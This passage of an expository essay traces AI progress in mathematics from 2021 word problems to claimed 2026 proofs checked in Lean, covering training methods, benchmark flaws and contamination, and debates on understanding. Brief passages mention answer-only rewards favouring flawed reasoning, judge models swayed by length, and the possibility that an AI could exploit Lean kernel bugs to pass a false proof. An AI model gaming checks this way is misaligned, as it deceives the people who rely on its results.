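Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects far more from AI than Kelly did but agrees that intelligence isn't enough on its own. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he lists five things that limit what more of it can achieve:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and equipment takes time to build.
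- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
- People impose limits through laws and habits, for instance by requiring clinical trials.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Amodei nevertheless guessed that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. The formula for faster thinking allows a tenfold gain only if waiting takes up less than a tenth of the time, which is unlikely in biology. His guess therefore depends on AI finding quicker experiments or running more of them at once. The AI proofs of 2026 fit his list well, because mathematicians don't have to collect measurements or wait for cells to grow.

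All five limits also apply to people. A six-month experiment takes a human scientist six months too, so the delay reduces a machine's possible lead but doesn't help the scientist keep up.

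## 2021–2026: language models learn to solve problems

In 2021, OpenAI gave the same test of simple word problems to its best system and to a small group of children aged nine to twelve. OpenAI reported that the children scored 60% and the system scored 55%. Mark Chen, now the company's chief research officer, remembers jumping up and down about such results. In October 2026 he told Mint that they were "things that we would laugh at now".

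The test came from a collection of 8,500 problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. VentureBeat reported in *Researchers find that large language models struggle with math* that GPT-3 and similar models solved only between 2.9% and 6.9% of more than 12,500 competition problems. The Berkeley researchers who tested the models thought better results would probably require new algorithms.

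### Next-word prediction and written-out steps

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers split the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the network gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average of

$$-\ln p(\text{actual next token}).$$

This number is 3.9 if the network gave the actual token a probability of 2%, and 0.7 if it gave 50%. To write something, the program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

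A network can learn some arithmetic this way, because being able to multiply helps it predict what comes after "six packs of twelve pens make". But it learns to continue a text as the writer would have, including any mistakes the writer would have made.

Long solutions were especially hard. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and never corrects itself, it gets an eight-step solution right only 66% of the time.

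Even so, models do much better when they write the steps down. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), a model with six billion weights solved 20.6% of the school problems with written steps and 5.2% without them. A likely reason is that the network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, so writing more tokens gives it more computation. It can also read its earlier results back from the text, much as a Turing machine reads its tape. In 2022, researchers from Tokyo and Google found that adding "Let's think step by step" to each question raised one model's score on these problems from 10% to 41%.

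Cobbe and colleagues got to 55% by adding a second network, called a verifier. They had the first network write 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer, and trained the verifier to tell which were right. On a new problem, the system wrote 100 solutions and gave the one the verifier rated highest. Adding the verifier helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

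They also estimated that a model without a verifier would need 10¹⁶ weights to solve 80% of the problems, nearly 60,000 times as many as GPT-3 had. Two years later, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 92%, and no developer has built a model anywhere near the estimated size. The estimate was too high because it assumed that the training method and data would stay the same.

### Training with verifiable rewards

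The verifier only chose among solutions, and its choices did not train the network that wrote them. Training with verifiable rewards lets the network learn from its own attempts, by giving it a training signal when an answer passes an automatic check.

Suppose the problem is: "Pens come in packs of 12. Ana buys 3 packs and gives away 7 pens. How many does she have left?"

1. *Sampling.* The model writes eight solutions. Two of them multiply first and then subtract, giving 36 − 7 = 29. The other six subtract first and get 5 × 3 = 15.
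2. *Checking.* A program compares each final answer with the stored answer, 29. The two right solutions get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the average is 0.25.
3. *Reinforcing.* Each solution's score is its reward minus the average, which is +0.75 for the right ones and −0.25 for the wrong ones. Training then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the right solutions more likely and those in the wrong solutions less likely.

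To see how quickly this can work, imagine that a single number θ determines the probability $p$ that the model multiplies first:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + 4p(1-p).$$

The second equation gives the average effect of step 3, with 4 as the size of the adjustment. The probability rises from 25% to 41%, then 65%, then 82% after three rounds. A real model has billions of weights, and changing them also affects how it handles other problems, which is the purpose of the training.

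If all eight solutions are wrong, they all get the same score, 0, and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need problems that the model can already solve occasionally. If it solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, eight attempts have an 8% chance of including a success, and 64 attempts have a 47% chance.

Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. A program that checks only the answer rewards these solutions the same as sound ones.

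The method resembles self-play in Go, except that developers have to supply the problems and a way to check the answers. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this kind of training, without any worked solutions to imitate, had raised one of its models' scores from 16% to 71% on the AIME, a math competition. The AIME suits the method because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which a program can easily check.

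Researchers disagree about whether the training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of four will solve it at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time, so a standard model with many attempts may do as well as a trained one. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, found that standard models did as well on one set of competition problems when both kinds were allowed the same total number of tokens. But the trained models did better on AIME problems and on moderately difficult puzzles. Even if the training only improves reliability, that is very useful, because a right answer among 16 doesn't help much if you can't tell which one it is.

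### More computation for each question

Models trained this way, called reasoning models, write out long working before they answer. They try an approach, check it and sometimes start again, so one slip no longer ruins the whole solution. Developers can also spend more computation by having a model answer the same question many times. OpenAI reported these results for its first reasoning model, o1, on the 2024 AIME:

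| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, an earlier model, one attempt | 12% |
| o1, one attempt | 74% |
| o1, most common answer from 64 attempts | 83% |
| o1, best of 1,000 attempts, chosen by a learned scoring program | 93% |

The new training raised the score much more than the extra attempts did. The last 19 points took about a thousand times as much computation.

Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* rates AIME problems between 2 and 6 on a scale where 10 is the hardest problem ever set in a high-school competition. In mid-2024, language models could solve only the easiest of these. According to Mint, OpenAI's best model scored 23% on the hardest problems in one competition test in mid-2023 and 95% at the end of 2024. The Berkeley researchers were partly right that better results would require new algorithms, but those algorithms arrived within a few years.

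### The Olympiad and FrontierMath

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the hardest of the school competitions. Contestants get six new problems worth seven points each and must write full proofs, so people have to grade their answers.

| Year | System | Points out of 42 | Gold-medal score | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | 29 | Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers |
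| 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think | 35 | 35 | The Olympiad's own graders |
| 2025 | An experimental OpenAI model | 35 | 35 | Three former medallists, for OpenAI |

The 2024 result is less impressive than a score one point short of gold suggests. People first translated the problems into Lean, the proof-checking language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. Both 2025 systems read the problems in English, wrote ordinary proofs and kept to the time limit. Neither solved the sixth problem, and five contestants got full marks.

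Epoch AI also runs FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems meant to stay difficult for longer. Mathematicians wrote its top level, Tier 4, to resemble research, with answers that a program can check. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, it had 50 problems, and the best score was about 5%. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version with 43 problems, after addressing errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on this version in September. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish between the best models.

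The two scores come from different versions of the test, but the corrections can't explain much of the gain. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the best model's score of 5% would mean it had solved only about 9% of the rest.

The problems still differ from most research problems in that each was stated so that it had a definite answer, which someone already knew.

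### Flawed and contaminated tests

High scores are weak evidence if the benchmark is faulty or if the model has already seen the answers, which is called contamination. The main example in Landgrebe and Smith's 2026 paper is SWE-benchVerified, in which models try to fix real faults in open-source software. Each fix is checked by running the project's own tests.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. The company had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct fixes. OpenAI also found that leading models from several companies could reproduce some reference solutions from memory.

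Tests that reject correct fixes make a model look worse than it is, while memorized solutions make it look better. About 82 of the 500 problems in the full set are flawed. Landgrebe and Smith also cite SWE-bench Pro, a newer test that uses private code. Leading models scored about 23% on it when it came out, while comparable models had scored over 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gap is partly because the new problems are longer and harder.

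There is further evidence that contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, is widespread. In one study, researchers hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could guess the hidden option, which is hard to do without having seen the question. A review of 55 studies concluded that no existing method detects contamination reliably in all circumstances.

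Companies can also choose which results to publish. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, some companies tested many versions of a model privately and published only the best result. If a company tests 20 equally good versions, and chance typically moves each rating by about 10 points, the highest-rated one will look about 19 points better than it really is.

Contamination may explain high scores on old public tests, but not the 2025 Olympiad results, because the organizers keep the problems secret until the contest. FrontierMath is less secure because OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, has had access to many of the problems and solutions. But Epoch withheld some, and a model could not have scored 97.6% without solving nearly all of those too.

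### Apple's puzzle study

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple wanted to avoid contamination and control the difficulty of each problem, so they used four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves.

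In "The Illusion of Thinking" (2025), Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with standard versions of the same models. The standard versions did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and both scored zero on large ones. As puzzles neared the size at which the reasoning models failed completely, these models also wrote shorter reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them an explicit algorithm did not help. The researchers concluded that these models had not learned to solve planning problems in general.

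Critics found faults in two of the puzzles. In River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the versions Apple used have no solution, because six or more pairs can't get across in a boat that holds three people. Failing those versions is therefore not evidence that a model reasons poorly.

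*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the Tower of Hanoi mostly tests whether a model can write a very long list without a mistake. In preliminary tests, models that had to write a program instead of listing all 32,767 moves solved the 15-disk version with very high accuracy, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. But this program appears in many textbooks, so the models may have remembered it.

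The next table shows how quickly small errors add up if a model writes out every move.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect list if 99% of moves are right | If 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* reports that the models deteriorated sharply beyond about eight disks. Running out of tokens can't have caused this, because eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,600 tokens at ten tokens a move, and the models could use up to 64,000. An error rate of about 1% a move would be enough to produce the collapse, even if the way the model reasons didn't change.

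Apple's study therefore found a weakness in the models of early 2025, which could not reliably carry out a long procedure without running a program. People are bad at this too, and normally write a program or use a machine. The weakness matters less for a model that can run programs. It is also poor evidence of a limit on how hard a problem models can solve, because finding a difficult proof may take far fewer steps than moving ten disks in the Tower of Hanoi.

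### A proof that learning is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make a much stronger claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They say they have proved that nobody can produce human-like intelligence by learning from data in any realistic amount of time. They accept that thinking is a kind of computation, but object to the fourth step of the argument, finding the program.

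They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect perfect examples of what people do in different situations. Each example consists of a situation and a behaviour. She has to find a program, no longer than some limit, that does slightly better than chance:

$$q \ge c + \epsilon(n).$$

In this condition, $q$ is the probability that the program does something a person might do in a randomly chosen situation, $c$ is the probability that a behaviour picked at random would pass the same test, and $n$ is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ can be tiny, as long as it does not shrink faster than every fixed power of $1/n$. She doesn't have to succeed every time.

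Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning. Their "Ingenia Theorem" is that AI-by-Learning is intractable. No method can do it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of $n$, under standard assumptions in computer science. They prove it by contradiction:

1. Take a problem that computer scientists already know is intractable. It gives examples that pair a string of bits with a single bit, 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts the single bit perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The problem is to find out which.
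2. Suppose a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists. Run it on these examples several times, and test the programs it produces on new examples.
3. If the best program beats guessing, a perfect program exists. If not, none does.
4. This would be a fast way to solve the intractable problem, so no fast method for AI-by-Learning can exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", however impressive it seems. They think the same of models of particular abilities such as reasoning and problem-solving.

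In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024) found the mistake in the second step. Dr. Ingenia's method has to work on examples of human behaviour, but the proof applies it to examples that may have nothing to do with people. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn from every possible kind of data, which computer scientists already knew.

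Real data have structure that makes learning easier. Nearby points in a photograph tend to have similar colours, for example, and human chess moves follow the rules of chess. By contrast, a short program can produce a cipher's output, but nobody without the key can learn to predict it from examples.

Guerzhoy also shows that the argument leads to false conclusions. Nothing in it depends on human behaviour, so replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs" would imply that learning to recognize objects in photographs is intractable. But neural networks have recognized objects well in a standard set of photographs since 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

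A defender could reply that people can encrypt messages with pen and paper, so human behaviour does include data that no one can learn to predict. Guerzhoy answers that failing to predict a message written with a secret key is uninteresting, because other people can't predict it either.

He doesn't claim to have proved the opposite. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour exactly in mathematical terms and then show that learning from it is intractable, and no one has done either.

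Even a repaired proof would not rule out machines that surpass scientists, because imitating people and solving problems are different tasks. AlphaGo Zero, for example, beat a network that better predicted professionals' moves. Training with verifiable rewards reinforces right answers, whether or not a person would have given them.

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts the main arguments against language models by the kind of limit they involve. He finds that surprisingly many come down to the claim that models can't learn some ability from a feasible amount of data. No one has proved such a claim for any human ability, so the best evidence comes from training and testing models.

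### Skills without an automatic check

Most of the progress has been on problems where a program can check the answer. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that people have already done the hard part of such problems by stating them clearly and defining success. Many other problems have no agreed statement or test of success. For example, it isn't obvious whether Venice should build flood barriers or raise its buildings.

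Roitblat also doubted that models could solve "insight" problems, which require a new way of looking at the question. One example is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard when two opposite corners are removed. Trying every arrangement would take a very long time. But each domino covers one black and one white square, and the missing corners are the same colour, so the dominoes can't cover the board. Roitblat thought models could repeat such solutions but not find new ones. That view is hard to maintain after the AI proofs of 2026, unless none of them needed an insight.

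His point about problems without a clear test of success is stronger. Without an automatic check, developers can ask people to rate answers or train another model to do it, but both are easier to fool than a comparison with a known answer. Landgrebe and Smith cite research in which models acting as judges preferred longer answers and were swayed by citations and formatting that had no bearing on correctness. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that their system improved as it chose from more solutions, up to about 400, and then got worse, probably because a larger set was more likely to include a wrong solution that fooled the verifier.

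Early results also suggested that this training helped with some tasks more than others. When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, human raters preferred an early version of it to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks. The gains may well have spread to more tasks in later models, but it is hard to tell by how much, because when answers can't be checked automatically, researchers have to measure progress with the same fallible judges that developers use in training.

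## 2026: AI proofs of open problems in mathematics

Unlike a FrontierMath problem, an open problem has no known answer to check a model's answer against. But if the model writes a proof in Lean, a computer can check each step. In 2026 AI systems proved many statements that mathematicians had tried for decades to prove, and one that had been open since 1859.

### From Erdős to Navier–Stokes

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, some much easier than others. According to Lean's timeline, people resolved problem 707 in October 2025 with a "vibe-coded" Lean proof, in which a language model wrote the code. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI describes this as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat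 famous problem.

OpenAI made a much bigger announcement on 8 September. It said its AI had proved that a smooth flow obeying the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", meaning reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million to anyone who could settle whether this can happen.

*AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* (Howlett, 2026) reports that people had done much of the groundwork. The equations in the Clay problem include a term for an outside force, which most experts left out because they thought it made no difference. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa realized that a carefully chosen force might cause the blow-up. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, spent about a year on this approach with help from Anthropic's models. On 15 August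 they proved that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, blow up.

Buckmaster alleged that news of their method then reached OpenAI, whose researchers completed the work with a single prompt. OpenAI denied the allegations. He also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for a competitor. Bubeck called this "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

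The dispute affects how we judge the model as well as the people. If the prompt included Buckmaster and Alpöge's unpublished ideas, the model had less to discover. It still had to get from the Euler equations to the Navier–Stokes equations, which the two mathematicians had not yet done.

### OpenAI's October results

On 6 October OpenAI put more than 700 manuscripts online. Counts of the results in them vary. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives 372, and Understanding AI gives 706. Quanta Magazine reported that most came from a single prompt, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

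One manuscript proves the computer scientist Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than one standard approximation method is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She found the manuscript impossible to read without AI help, and said the proof introduces a strange new kind of code, unlike the ones experts had been using.

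Another manuscript proves that no procedure can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. An AI system running on a computer had therefore found a new limit on what computers can do, and it could prove that the limit exists without exceeding it.

Three weeks later OpenAI announced three more results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) lists them as a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions, a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, "exists" in the mathematical sense. The Exponential Time Hypothesis limits how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. Most experts had assumed it was true, so the model can't just have been confirming what people already believed.

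The Yang–Mills claim is the most doubtful. OpenAI at first gave its 1,147-page proof only to a committee of five physicists, who later released the Lean code. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University points out that the official description of the prize problem rules out this weak kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties of the theory, which he says OpenAI has not done. Lean can't settle the disagreement, because Woit's objection is that the proof shows less than the problem asks for, not that it is wrong.

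### November

In early November a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made in 2009. The conjecture concerns low-degree polynomials that take a list of bits and give a number between 0 and 1. If the value of such a polynomial varies enough, then changing some single bit must change it noticeably. An ordinary computer could therefore imitate a quantum one by repeatedly looking up the most influential bit, which means that quantum computers have no very large advantage on yes-or-no questions about random data.

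Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says that the company used its own software with an internal Claude model and that he doesn't know how much the software contributed. He believed the proof because it had a Lean certificate and because four researchers at MIT and Stanford had already written a clear explanation of it.

Alpöge and his collaborators released three results on 20 November. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked them from best to least digested. The proof that the Euler equations blow up with no outside force was readable. The similar proof for Navier–Stokes, which was stronger than OpenAI's, still needed to be written up properly. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed only as Lean code.

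On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a conjecture by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, usually written VP ≠ VNP. It compares two numbers that can be calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables there is a fast way to calculate the determinant using only addition and multiplication, and Valiant conjectured that there is none for the permanent. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the number of operations that the two proofs show to be necessary for an *n* × *n* table:

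$$\text{Anthropic: } e^{\Omega\left((\log n)^{4/3}\right)}, \qquad \text{OpenAI: } e^{\Omega\left((\log n)^{5/4}\right)}.$$

Here $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times". Both numbers grow faster than any fixed power of $n$, as the conjecture requires. The best known method takes about $2^n$ operations, so the number actually needed could be far higher.

The next day OpenAI claimed to have settled how fast computers can multiply matrices. The method taught in schools takes about $n^3$ operations for two $n \times n$ matrices. In the 1960s Volker Strassen lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.81, and later researchers lowered it to about 2.37. OpenAI's October release included a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and in its November manuscript OpenAI claimed that no method can do better. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was more impressed by the November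 claim, because it rules out every faster method, including those nobody has thought of. Many of his colleagues had been confident that the exponent was exactly 2.

| Problem | Who posed it | How much people guided the AI | How people checked it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes blow-up with an outside force | Clay Institute, from a much older question | One prompt, according to Buckmaster, but the approach came from people | Lean | Formally verified; the written proof differs from the Lean one |
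| Unique Games Conjecture | Subhash Khot | Probably little, since most October results took one prompt | Lean | Formally verified; almost nobody understood it when it came out |
| Yang–Mills existence | Clay Institute | OpenAI said little | Lean and a committee of physicists | Disputed as an answer to the prize problem |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Aaronson and Ambainis | A company ran Claude with its own software | Lean and human experts | Proved, with a readable explanation |
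| Riemann hypothesis | Bernhard Riemann | Alpöge chose the approach and worked with Claude for weeks | Lean and several independent checkers | Formally verified; explanations incomplete; no prize decision |
| VP ≠ VNP | Leslie Valiant | Unclear | Lean, for two separate proofs | Formally verified |
| Matrix multiplication exponent of 9/4 | Open since Strassen's work | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI's claim, which Aaronson expects to hold |

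### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type, which is a description of a kind of data, and a proof as a program that produces data of that type. To check the proof, a computer only has to check that the program has that type. This idea is called the Curry–Howard correspondence (The Indian Express, *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*).

Here is a Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

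```
theorem even_plus_even (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

The first line states the theorem. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems, defines an even number as one that equals some number added to itself. The next two lines therefore name the halves of *a* and *b*, so that *a* = *k* + *k* and *b* = *m* + *m*. The last line gives *k* + *m* as half of *a* + *b*, and an automatic procedure called `omega` does the remaining arithmetic. If the last line gave only *k*, Lean would report an error.

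Procedures such as `omega` may contain mistakes, so Lean requires them to produce a full proof in its basic language. A small program called the kernel then checks that proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

A file can pass this check and still be misleading. Its author could redefine "even" to include every number, which would make the theorem true but worthless. The author can also add an assumption as an axiom or mark an unfinished step with `sorry`. People therefore need to examine the statement and the list of assumptions, but not the proof.

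### What the Riemann hypothesis says

Riemann studied the function

$$\zeta(s) = \frac{1}{1^s} + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \cdots,$$

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers $s$ for which the sum itself has no finite value. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and also at infinitely many other points. The Riemann hypothesis is that all these other points have a real part of exactly 1/2.

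The points matter because they determine how evenly prime numbers are spread out. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains this by imagining that each number $x$ has a probability of $1/\ln x$ of being prime. You would then expect about 78,627 primes up to a million. There are actually 78,498, an error of 129. The hypothesis implies that the error up to $n$ is never much more than $\sqrt{n}$, which is 1,000 for a million.

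Earlier in the autumn, AI had proved the weaker statement that the real parts are never more than 3/8 away from 1/2. They could then be as high as 7/8, and the error could be about $n^{7/8}$. For $n = 10^{24}$, that is 10²¹, or about 5% of the number of primes up to $n$. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error is nearer 10¹².

The generalized Riemann hypothesis is the same claim about a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Number theorists have proved many results by assuming it, so a proof of the hypothesis would prove all of those results too.

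### Who contributed what

Alpöge says he found the proof "working with Claude" and describes the collaboration in a four-page statement. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar hypothesis in a simpler setting, where polynomials replace whole numbers.

Stepanov's trick was to construct a polynomial that has every solution of a problem as a repeated root. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, counting repeated ones, so if each solution is a root repeated ten times, there can be at most ten solutions. But mathematicians use calculus to tell whether a root is repeated, and nothing like calculus works on whole numbers.

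Alpöge's substitute was a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. He says he had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a toy problem, and found the right setting for trying this on the real problem. Claude then progressed further than he had. He credits it with dozens of striking steps, such as suggesting a chain of $\sqrt{X}$ lifts to count primes up to $X$. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes much of this account in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

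The statement's timeline covers just under six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November, although Alpöge and Claude had already worked together for months on other problems. It begins with OpenAI's release of a result related to Stepanov's method, so the proof relied on another company's AI as well as on earlier mathematicians.

Alpöge is our only source for how the work was divided, and his employer sells Claude. But he also makes unflattering admissions. He says he hasn't mastered some of the mathematics in the later part of the argument, and that his description of it, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

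### What the Lean and Mathlib communities certified

Alpöge published about 17.4 million lines of Lean and no written proof. He said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later called this a joke. For comparison, Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* reports that Axiom's AI agents turned 7,654 pages of human mathematics into about 16 million lines.

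Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had posted four questions to ask about any Lean proof that an AI has written. Torres matches them with the checks that people ran on Alpöge's code:

1. *Does the formal statement match the real problem?* Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year earlier, so nobody could have adapted it to suit this proof.
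2. *Does the code compile?* All 175,187 files did. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled them independently, and TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* says that dozens of other people did too.
3. *Does it prove that statement?* Two separate tools compared the theorem that the code proves with the statement in Mathlib and found that they match.
4. *Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?* Several checkers that different people had written, in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

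On 21 November the two organizations behind Lean and Mathlib announced full confidence in the proof. According to the Russian report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), some repeat checks were still running the next day, but none of the completed ones had found an error. The proof covers the original Riemann hypothesis and its extension to all Dirichlet L-functions, but no wider family.

The announcement certifies that the theorem is true, as far as anyone can establish by checking the code, but it doesn't explain why. It also isn't enough to win the prize. Under the Clay Institute's rules, as summarized in International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the author has to publish the solution in a suitable outlet, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it.

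Lean itself could accept a false proof. Aaronson said that people had used past bugs in its kernel to prove that 0 = 1, and he thought a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such a bug, though he saw no sign that this had happened. A false proof would have to exploit errors in several programs at once to fool all the checkers. Aaronson also noted that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, whereas several results without one had failed.

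### Proofs that nobody yet understands

The mathematician Henry Cohn thinks that people who celebrate these answers misunderstand what mathematics is for. *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) argues that answers are useful but that the main goal of academic mathematics is understanding, and that people who lack it can't tell which question to ask. Cohn says an impenetrable solution is barely progress, and he finds current models much better at solving problems than at explaining their solutions, which are often messy, badly motivated and full of unnecessary calculation.

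In *After Math*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) go further and deny that AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives mathematicians ideas they can use elsewhere. Logical proofs used to be intelligible too, because no one could write an enormously complicated one without first grasping why the theorem was true. An AI can now produce a logical proof that isn't intelligible, and they call such a proof an answer rather than a solution.

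They are right that the two have separated. But whether a smooth flow can blow up is a well-posed question, and a valid proof answers it correctly, which is all that problem-solving intelligence requires. Their objection is much stronger against the claim that AI can do a mathematician's whole job, which also includes explaining results and developing theories. They make this point themselves when they say that mathematics is about more than solving problems.

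People may also come to understand the proofs fairly soon. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published a version of the Riemann proof that is 99.6% shorter, at about 76,000 lines of code. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has explained the basic argument in 15 steps. A central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. For example, a whole number divisible by 2²⁰ is either zero or more than a million in size, so if you can show that it is smaller than a million, it must be zero.

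Much longer explanations, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, have also appeared, but AI wrote much of them and nobody independent has reviewed them in full. Aaronson expects that people will need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves. His general reply to the objection is that slow understanding is no reason to deny that the problems have been solved.

Tao accepts the results but worries about their effects. In a lecture on 9 October, he said that continuing to blindly optimize problem-solving alone was now harming mathematics. His concern suggests that AI is good at solving problems.

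### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

OpenAI published both a written proof and a Lean proof of its Navier–Stokes result. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the two proofs are different. In one lemma, for instance, the written version bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version needs five. Elsewhere the proofs reach different bounds by different arguments.

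They give a simple example of how this can happen. Suppose you want to prove that

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

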